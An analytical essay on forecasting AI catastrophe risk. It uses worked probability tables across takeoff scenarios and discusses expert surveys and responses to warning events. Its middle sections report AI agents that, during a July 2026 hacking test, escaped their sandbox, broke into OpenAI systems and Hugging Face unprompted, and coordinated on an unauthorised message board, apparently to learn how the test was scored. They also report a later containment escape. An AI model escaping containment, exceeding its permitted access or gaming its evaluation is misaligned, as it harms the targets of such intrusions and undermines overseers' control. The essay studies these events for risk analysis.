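Two forecasters accept this table but disagree about takeoff. Forecaster A gives the three scenarios probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 percent, in the order of the table. Forecaster B gives them 15, 25 and 60 percent. A's overall level for misalignment is 60% × 20 + 25% × 18 + 15% × 8, or 17.7 percent. The same calculation for each source gives:

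| | A's level | A's share | B's level | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 17.7% | 59% | 12.3% | 45% |
| Small-group seizure of power | 6.25% | 21% | 4.0% | 15% |
| Misuse and war | 3.75% | 13% | 6.0% | 22% |
| Structural risk | 2.15% | 7% | 4.85% | 18% |
| Total | 29.85% | | 27.15% | |

Misalignment has the largest share of risk for both forecasters. The second largest is a seizure of power for A and misuse and war for B. If the probability of the middle scenario stays at 25 percent, misuse and war overtake a seizure of power when the probability of a fast takeoff with one leader falls below 35 percent.

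Misalignment is the largest risk here under any takeoff forecast, because it has the highest level in all three rows. Someone certain of a fast takeoff with one leader would give it 65 percent of the total risk, and someone certain of a slow takeoff with many leaders would give it 32 percent, which is still the largest share. If the same source leads in every scenario, changing the takeoff forecast can't change which risk is largest, so this pattern is worth checking for before doing any arithmetic.

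The example leaves out a slow takeoff with one leader, which has the same effect as giving that scenario a probability of zero. The simple mapping associates this scenario with a seizure of power. Suppose its levels are 8, 12, 4 and 4 percent, in the order of the columns. With the four probabilities based on Alexander's forecast, the overall levels are 10.8 percent for misalignment, 5.2 for a seizure of power, 5.7 for misuse and war, and 5.15 for structural risk. A seizure of power was clearly last in B's ranking but is now within half a point of second place.

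Some people average the shares instead of the levels. The error is small in this example because total risk is similar in every scenario, but it can be large when total risk differs between them. Suppose misalignment makes up 90 percent of a 60 percent total risk if takeoff is fast, and 20 percent of a 5 percent total risk if it is slow. If the two speeds are equally likely, averaging the shares gives 55 percent. The correct share is 85 percent, because most of the total risk comes from the fast scenario.

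### Testing the ranking

B's ranking is less secure than it looks. Of the 8 points of misalignment risk in the slow scenario, suppose 5 come from stories like part I of Christiano's essay, where AI systems pursue what people can measure. Someone who classifies these as structural moves 5 points from one column to the other. Someone else might think alignment is half as likely to fail. The table shows what each change does to B's levels:

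| | Misalignment | Small-group seizure of power | Misuse and war | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's original levels | 12.3% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 4.85% |
| Move the 5 points | 9.3% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 7.85% |
| Halve misalignment everywhere | 6.15% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 4.85% |
| Move the 5 points, then halve | 4.65% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 7.85% |

Moving the points puts structural risk in second place. Halving misalignment risk leaves it almost level with misuse and war. With both changes, structural risk comes first with 35 percent of the total and misalignment falls to third with 21 percent. The same changes don't change A's ranking. A gives the slow scenario only a 15 percent chance, so moving the points has little effect, and misalignment stays first at 8.5 percent, compared with 6.25 percent for a seizure of power.

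Combining misuse and war in one column can change the ranking. If B's 6 points are half misuse and half war, each risk is at 3 percent, below a seizure of power. The two also respond differently to the number of leading projects, so a ranking should list them separately.

Herrington's tool has two features that make such tests easier. One calculates how much the final probability changes when each input changes slightly. For B, an extra point of misalignment risk in the slow scenario adds 0.6 points overall, while an extra point in the fast scenario with one leader adds only 0.15. B should therefore spend more time on the slow-scenario estimate. The other compares two people's numbers to find the *crux*, the input that accounts for most of their disagreement.

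The same comparison can separate the effect of a takeoff forecast from the effect of other beliefs. Suppose forecaster C has B's takeoff forecast but thinks misalignment is half as likely as B does to cause a catastrophe in every scenario. C's overall level for misalignment is then 6.15 percent, compared with 17.7 percent for A.

| | A's level becomes | C's level becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the other's takeoff forecast | 12.3% | 8.85% |
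| Adopt the other's view of alignment | 8.85% | 12.3% |

Each forecaster would move further by accepting the other's view of alignment than by accepting the other's takeoff forecast. Their takeoff forecasts are already far apart, but they differ on alignment by only a factor of two, which is a small disagreement on that question. Moving from certainty in the slow scenario to certainty in a fast takeoff with one leader multiplies the misalignment risk in the table by 2.5. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent, a 250-fold difference. Those estimates cover every source of risk and include the groups' views on when AI will arrive, so alignment explains only part of the difference. Even so, takeoff speed would need a far larger effect than it has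 in this example to explain much of it.

### What a single number hides

Lohn argues that a probability mixes what someone knows with what they are guessing. He imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, because one side has a star, and at most four in six, because two sides are blank. Lohn calls the lower figure *belief* and the upper one *plausibility*, and the gap between them measures ignorance. Someone asked for a single probability might answer one in three, because a third of the visible sides have stars.

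A 25 percent chance of an AI catastrophe could likewise come from an expert who sees strong evidence on both sides or from one who has hardly any evidence. In Lohn's notation, the first expert might be 25 percent certain of catastrophe, 75 percent certain of no catastrophe, and 0 percent ignorant. The second might be 0.1 percent certain of catastrophe, 0.3 percent certain of no catastrophe, and 99.6 percent ignorant. Lohn suggests also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

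Anyone ranking the risks should give a range for each and check whether the ranges overlap. If B thinks the misalignment levels could be anything from half to one and a half times those in the table, misalignment's overall level runs from 6.15 to 18.45 percent and its share from 29 to 55 percent. It stays first, though only just at the low end. But if the level for misuse and war could also be half as large again, at 9 percent, B can't tell which of the two is first. It would then be more accurate to say that either could be first, followed by the rest, than to rank all four in order.

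### Same expected pace, different fears

People who expect the same takeoff rank the dangers differently. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) sorts experts' public statements into three groups. Supporters of the *dominance doctrine* expect the first actor with superintelligence to be able to disable its opponents' defences easily. Supporters of the *extinction doctrine* expect people to lose control of superintelligence, probably leading to human extinction. Both groups mostly think AI will soon do AI research and speed up progress enormously, and both think a superintelligence that escaped control would be unstoppable. They disagree about whether developers will be able to control superintelligence.

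The worked example can represent this disagreement without changing A's takeoff forecast. If A's misalignment levels fall to a quarter of those in the table because alignment is easy, and the levels for a seizure of power double because obedient AI can be used to carry it out, a seizure of power makes up 55 percent of the total and misalignment 19 percent. The outcome that proponents of the dominance doctrine fear most, a rival state ruling the world, would first have to be assigned to a risk category. It counts as a seizure of power if a few people control that state's AI and use it to take over, and as war if the catastrophe is the attack that puts them in charge.

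Supporters of the third doctrine, the *replacement doctrine*, expect AI to take over many jobs without overturning the basic rules of economics and geopolitics. Most of them expect slower progress. But Amadori and colleagues say this doctrine also fits essays by Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who both predict dramatic progress within a few years. So expecting rapid progress is compatible with all three doctrines.

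Amadori and colleagues don't count how many experts hold each view, and many experts hold a mixture. They note that supporters of the dominance doctrine often see a significant chance of catastrophe if control fails, and that some supporters of the extinction doctrine worry that a race between superpowers would make developers cut corners on safety. The doctrines are therefore a poor guide to any one person's probabilities, but they are better evidence that a question about pace can't replace a question about control.

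### Why published estimates don't fill in the table

The most direct published estimate of shares comes from the 2021 survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett. They wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and divide 100 percent among five scenarios and "other". Three scenarios involved misaligned AI: a takeover by one superintelligence, and the scenarios described in the two parts of Christiano's essay. The other two were war and misuse.

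The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five scenarios and 20 percent for "other". These figures look like shares but add up to no more than 82.5 percent, because the medians come from different people. The averages do add up to about 100:

| Scenario | Average answer |
|---|---|
| One superintelligence takes over | 16% |
| Christiano's essay, part I | 18% |
| Christiano's essay, part II | 16% |
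| War and misuse together | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

Respondents disagreed strongly, even though the averages were similar. For every scenario, at least one person gave an answer of 70 percent or more, and 77 percent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 percent or less. Sixty-nine percent had lowered their estimate for a takeover by one superintelligence since they entered the field. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett thought these respondents might have come to believe that other catastrophes were more likely to happen first, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean they had given up on fast takeoff.

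The survey can't supply risk levels for the worked example because it assumes a catastrophe has happened, so it gives shares but no total risk to multiply them by. It also doesn't separate fast takeoffs from slow ones. If each kind of takeoff contributes half the total risk, a 50 percent share for misalignment could mean 50 percent in both, which would make takeoff speed irrelevant to the ranking, or 80 percent in one and 20 percent in the other, which would make it very important.

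A newer and larger study has a different gap. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030. They did so twice, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as usual and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks:

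| Risk | Carry on as usual | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

These estimates depend on policy, not takeoff, but they show how a ranking of risks can change with the scenario. Environmental harm stays at 12 percent with practical efforts, which puts it above both misalignment and competition between developers. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of those efforts short, so experts may have imagined different policies. Two people filling in a row labelled "slow takeoff" could likewise imagine different scenarios unless the label includes the takeoff speed and the number of leading projects.

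Alexander's estimates instead assume that AI reaches a point where people could no longer stop it if it wanted to eliminate them. *My AI Opinions* puts the chance that the first such AIs would want to do so at 20 percent. If they don't, it gives a 30 percent chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way. The 30 percent applies only to the remaining 80 percent of cases, so it adds 24 points, for a total risk of 44 percent. Those 24 points cover partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so misalignment could account for anywhere from 45 percent to nearly all of the total.

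| Estimate | What it assumes | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 survey | AI has already led to an existential catastrophe | Extinction or permanent loss of potential |
| Saeri and colleagues | One of two policies, from late 2025 to late 2030 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society |
| Alexander | AI passes the point where people could stop it | Elimination of humanity or permanent loss of potential |
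| Forethought newsletter's 23 percent | Superintelligence arrives this century and obeys | Fewer than 25 people controlling the future |

None of the four gives separate figures for fast and slow takeoff. Putting their figures in the same table would be worse than guessing, because the result would look like evidence. For example, 21 percent for weapons and 23 percent for a seizure of power would make the two risks look about equally dangerous, although the figures cover different outcomes and periods and rest on different assumptions.

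### Double counting

Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if everyone carries on as usual, and the other six at least 5 percent. These figures add up to at least 210 percent. The total can exceed 100 percent because one event can belong to several categories and several catastrophes can happen in the same five years. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI helping to make a bioweapon could count both as a dangerous capability and under weapons, and they warn against using the figures to work out the chance of at least one catastrophe. It would also be a mistake to divide one of the 24 figures by their sum and treat the result as that risk's share.

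Double counting is obvious when the total exceeds 100 percent, but smaller overlaps don't push the total that high. Suppose 3 of the 7 points for misuse and war in the slow scenario come from wars started by misaligned military AI, and the misalignment column already includes them. Removing them from misuse and war lowers B's level for that source from 6.0 to 4.2 percent, below its level for structural risk. Barak's list of bad outcomes in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* would cause the same problem, because he says his families of scenarios are not mutually exclusive.

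The forecaster can check the table by separately estimating the chance of no catastrophe. In the slow scenario the four levels add up to 25 percent, so this estimate should be 75 percent. If 80 percent seems more accurate, the forecaster has counted something twice or set one of the levels too high.

### Mixed definitions of catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues compared their results with forecasting tournaments that put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. One reason for the difference is that a tournament they cite set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million. The tournaments also used different forecasters, which may explain part of the gap. A ranking that takes its misuse figure from one study and its misalignment figure from the other could mostly reflect the difference in thresholds.

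Changing the threshold for every risk can also reorder the risks. Suppose that four fifths of the misalignment catastrophes in B's table are existential, as are half of those from a seizure of power or structural causes and a fifth of those from misuse and war. Misalignment's share then rises from 45 to 64 percent, and misuse and war falls from second place to last, with 8 percent. Both rankings can be right because they count different disasters, so quoting one to dispute the other is a mistake. The usual sign of mixed thresholds is a list in which some entries are about extinction and others are about money or deaths in the millions.

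### Treating speed and alignment as independent

The third mistake is to use the same estimate of the chance that alignment fails in every row. Alexander thinks a good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work would lower the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, compared with a mediocre team in a hurry. A fast takeoff gives everyone less time. Suppose the risk from misalignment is 30 percent in a fast takeoff and 10 percent in a slow one, and the chance of a fast takeoff is 40 percent. The overall risk from misalignment is then 18 percent. If new evidence doubles the chance of a fast takeoff to 80 percent, the overall risk should rise to 26 percent, but someone who had written 18 percent in both rows would still get 18 percent.

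The difficulty of alignment might affect takeoff speed. If badly aligned AI is too unreliable to do research, alignment problems will slow takeoff, so fast takeoffs will tend to be those where alignment was easier. If careless companies move fastest, fast takeoffs will tend to be those where alignment was harder. Suppose misalignment has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a fast takeoff if alignment is hard and a 4 percent chance if it is easy. With even odds that alignment is hard, the risk is 22 percent. If alignment is hard in only 30 percent of fast takeoffs, the risk is about 15 percent, and if it is hard in 70 percent of them, about 29 percent. The right input is therefore the probability that alignment is hard *given* a fast takeoff, rather than the overall probability that it is hard.

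Correlated opinions also make it harder to judge someone else's ranking. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. On a five-point scale of agreement, academics averaged 3.2 on whether AGI is too far away to worry about and 2.9 on whether people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Safety researchers averaged 1.9 and 1.3. Only about ten safety researchers took part, only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and the first statement is about when AGI will arrive, not how long takeoff will last. But if beliefs about timing and control are correlated, people who expect a fast takeoff may rank misalignment first without having worked out how speed affects it. Asking them to fill in the row for a slow takeoff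 too would show how much of their ranking depends on the forecast.

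## Adjusting for disasters and warning events

A *warning event* is a visible AI failure or attack, short of catastrophe, that could change what people do. For example, if an AI system shuts down a power grid halfway through a ten-year takeoff, governments might halt the next training run, or they might order their own laboratories to hurry. Such reactions can change both the speed of takeoff and the number of projects near the lead, and therefore the ranking of risks. Multiplying scenario probabilities by risk levels doesn't account for these changes, because it treats speed and the number of leading projects as fixed.

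### Four ways an event can change takeoff

Most people hope that a disaster or warning event would lead to a slowdown, in which companies pause or legislatures pass safety rules. A slowdown makes misuse, war and gradual loss of control matter more relative to misalignment, because they depend more on how many years pass, while misalignment depends more on how far AI advances. If only one country slows down, its rivals catch up, which also increases the number of leading projects. A pause can also lead to faster progress afterwards if companies keep buying chips during it.

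An event can also speed up takeoff. An AI that breaks into well-defended computers alarms safety researchers, but military leaders may want that capability. A government that sees a foreign company's agents do this by accident might expect the foreign army to do it on purpose soon, and respond by putting more money into its own AI programme and loosening the checks on it. Misalignment then matters more because developers have less time for testing. War also becomes a greater concern because each side fears that the other is about to pull ahead.

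Governments might instead limit who can use the strongest models, or take over the companies that make them. This leaves fewer outsiders able to misuse AI, but makes it easier for a small group to seize power, because the people who still have access are mostly executives and officials. If two rival governments do this, the risk of war may also rise.

The last possibility is that people stop trusting the leading AI project. If an American company's AI agents break into another country's health service, that country has a reason to pay for its own model. With more projects, there are more developers who could be careless, more models that outsiders can get hold of, and more competitive pressure to remove people from decisions. The risks of misuse and gradual loss of control therefore increase in importance the most.

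One event can set off several of these reactions. A company might pause while its rival hurries, and restrictions in one country might persuade others to start their own programmes. We therefore can't tell from an event's severity which way takeoff will change.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models escaped their closed environment, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

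Three investigators from the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board. METR's report of the same name (2026) found that about 700 of them had joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored.

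Fortune (2026) traced the incident's origins to 7 May, two months before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face knew that the attacker was an AI agent but did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later.

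Other break-ins came to light afterwards. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) lists one at the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, and others at two American government agencies. Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered the American ones, which OpenAI hadn't noticed.

### What the responses changed

OpenAI made the largest documented changes. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company also postponed its largest planned training run and extended its monitoring, which added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work being monitored. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed a new model, Astra, as the first to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability and set out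 the safeguards for releasing it.

On 20 September, another research model got limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had also failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without live internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. It also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI still only aspires to full "safety cases", the structured arguments about a model's risks described in its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

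In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By 2 September, it had paused some training as well (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

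The White House chose self-regulation. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The companies agreed to hire outside auditors, but Görgen points out that the auditors will report to the companies' own boards and that no public authority will receive the reports. Deadlines were set later, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is none for the auditors to finish.

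Other public responses had produced even less by early December. Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* compares the main proposals in Congress, and EconoTimes describes California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Axios reported the September U.S.-China agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, and Catherine Thorbecke covered the November talks in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

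| | Done by early December 2026 | Promised or requested |
|---|---|---|
| **White House accord** | Six companies signed and agreed deadlines | Auditors and monitoring teams by 31 December; minimum standards for safety controls by 31 January |
| **Congress** | No new law | Three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models |
| **California** | A lawsuit over at least 80 escapes from test environments | A court order requiring safeguards |
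| **United States and China** | Two rounds of talks between their presidents | A regular AI dialogue, a channel for AI incidents and unspecified "joint guardrails" |

The clearest changes are inside the companies, and outsiders know about them mostly from the companies' own accounts.

### Whether progress slowed

MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) records that OpenAI says its new security work caused "delays to frontier research", and that two of its staff told a security conference the company was deliberately slowing research. The delay was probably small, because the two pauses lasted about 25 days in total and neither stopped all the company's work. Even if all work had stopped for those 25 days, the tasks AI can complete would be only about 15 percent shorter than otherwise, since their length was doubling about every 110 days. New models often bring bigger jumps,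 so such a delay is hard to detect in public test scores.

Monitoring slows research for longer than a pause does. If it added 20 percent to the computing power needed for all of OpenAI's research, the company would have about 17 percent less for everything else. In Tadepalli's model, software progress would then be about 8 percent slower. That is an upper estimate, since OpenAI doesn't monitor all its computing this way.

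The number of leading developers didn't change either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still close together at the end of the year. But 25 days is longer than the gap of roughly two weeks between them, so a pause by one company could easily change which one leads. Each company therefore has a reason to keep its pauses short unless the others pause too.

There were slight signs of other reactions. OpenAI and Anthropic released some models to selected partners first, which is a mild form of restricted access. Australia has more reason to distrust OpenAI, which, according to Görgen, learned of the Medicare break-in in August but told the government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Neither development appears to have changed the number of leading projects so far. The response to what happened in July therefore supports at most a small reduction in forecasts of takeoff speed and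 no change in the expected number of leading projects.

### Whether warnings make a slow takeoff safer

Davidson and others expect a slow takeoff to be safer partly because it gives people more time to notice warning signs. The July break-in gives this view some support. According to a New York Times report that Görgen cites, OpenAI employees had warned management months earlier that nobody was monitoring the new models adequately during tests. They were told the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule, and their concerns were acted on only after the break-in.

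But a warning helps only if people notice it, identify the right cause, fix that cause and do so in time. If the chances of these steps are 80, 60, 50 and 50 percent, an event leads to a useful response 12 percent of the time. The chance of at least one useful response is 23 percent with two independent events and 72 percent with ten. The argument that a slow takeoff would be safer is that it would leave time for more of these events.

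But the responses wouldn't be independent, because the same competition and institutions would shape all of them. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that commercial pressure blocks every useful response, and that otherwise each event has a 24 percent chance of producing one. The average is still 12 percent per event, but ten events now have only a 47 percent chance of producing at least one useful response, and more events could never raise that chance above 50 percent.

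Governments could plausibly misread the cause of a warning event. For five days in July, Hugging Face couldn't rule out that criminals had sent the agent. If OpenAI had kept quiet, governments might have treated the break-in as misuse and restricted public access to hacking tools. That would have done little about misaligned agents inside an AI company.

People can also fix the symptom and leave the cause. The Decoder reported that METR has called for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. OpenAI says it has extended its alignment training, but its most concrete changes are barriers, monitoring and ways to stop a model. These measures are worth having, and OpenAI's monitors detected the September escape after the company had missed several earlier ones. But the measures don't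 show that its models have become less inclined to break out.

Some alignment researchers think the most dangerous case may be one where patches work until AI becomes very capable, because each success encourages people to trust AI with more. If patches worked at every level of ability, developers could fix each problem as it appeared, and if patches never worked, repeated failures might persuade people to stop.

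Optimists can point out that governments haven't used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, even when it might have given them a temporary advantage. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* instead compares AI with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and broadly agreed about the danger in the 1980s, but emissions continued. Leaders who start a nuclear war can expect to suffer for it quickly, whereas the harm from emissions is slow and falls mostly on other people. The damage from the July break-in was quick and easy to see, as it would be in a nuclear war, but it happened to another company, much as emissions mostly harm other people.

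A fast takeoff would leave much less time to act on warnings, which may be a bigger problem than how many warnings there are. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most aren't known to have caused harm outside the companies. The number of incidents depends heavily on how many agents are running, so a fast takeoff involving millions of AI agents doing research could also produce plenty of warnings.

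The September 2026 GovAI paper, co-written by Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks, describes a scenario in which a year's worth of advances takes only weeks. It warns, "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." The paper also says that an explosion is far from certain, since a shortage of computing power, long training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it. It calls for governments to require incident reports and to create ways to pause AI development before anyone needs them.

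In 2026, the White House accord came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility, and the companies took about two more months to agree on a deadline for hiring auditors. Most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act, one of the proposals in Congress, would take 18 months to start. A two-month takeoff that began on the day of a warning would end before any of these steps. A government that already had auditors in place and the power to order a pause might still be able to act on a warning in a fast takeoff.

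### Adding a warning event to a forecast

A forecaster can include these reactions by adding a branch before the takeoff scenarios. This takes three estimates:

- the chance that a warning event big enough to change policy happens early enough to affect takeoff
- the chance of each response if it does
- the probabilities of the takeoff scenarios after each response

The table starts with the four scenarios based on Alexander's forecast and lists their probabilities in this order: fast with one leader, fast with several, slower with one, slower with several. It keeps the risk levels from that example, except that racing adds three points to misuse and war in every scenario, because governments that feel threatened are more likely to fight. All the new numbers are invented.

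| Response to the event | Chance | Scenario probabilities (%) | Misalignment | Small-group seizure of power | Misuse and war | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little lasting change | 40% | 15, 10, 15, 60 | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| Pauses or regulation | 20% | 5, 5, 15, 75 | 9.1% | 4.7% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Racing | 15% | 25, 30, 10, 35 | 14.0% | 5.5% | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Restricted access or state control | 15% | 25, 5, 40, 30 | 11.5% | 7.9% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
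| Rival programmes | 10% | 5, 15, 5, 75 | 10.1% | 3.9% | 6.5% | 5.8% |

If the event has a 60 percent chance of happening, and the original forecast applies when it doesn't, the overall risk levels are 10.9 percent for misalignment, 5.3 percent for a seizure of power, 5.9 percent for misuse and war, and 5.1 percent for structural risk. Each is within a quarter of a percentage point of the original forecast, because the responses largely cancel out.

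The branch is still useful because the ranking of risks depends on the response. Misuse and war come second in every row except restricted access, where a seizure of power comes second. If companies also used a slowdown to cut the risk from misalignment by a third, from 9.1 to 6.1 percent, it would fall just below misuse and war. Once an event has happened and the response is clear, the forecaster can use only the row for that response.

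A warning event is also evidence about how hard alignment is, whatever people do in response. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that an event like the July break-in had a 60 percent chance of happening if alignment is hard and a 30 percent chance if it is easy. The break-in should raise their estimate that alignment is hard to 67 percent. If the risk from misalignment in a fast takeoff is 40 percent when alignment is hard and 4 percent when it is easy, as assumed earlier, the overall risk in that scenario rises from 22 to 28 percent. This update changes the risk levels within scenarios, whereas people's response to the event changes how likely each scenario is.

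Before adding the branch, the forecaster should check whether the takeoff forecast already accounts for people's reactions. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down, so a branch in which somebody does can be added to their forecast. A forecaster who has already moved the dates back because they expect regulation would count the same slowdown twice by adding the branch.
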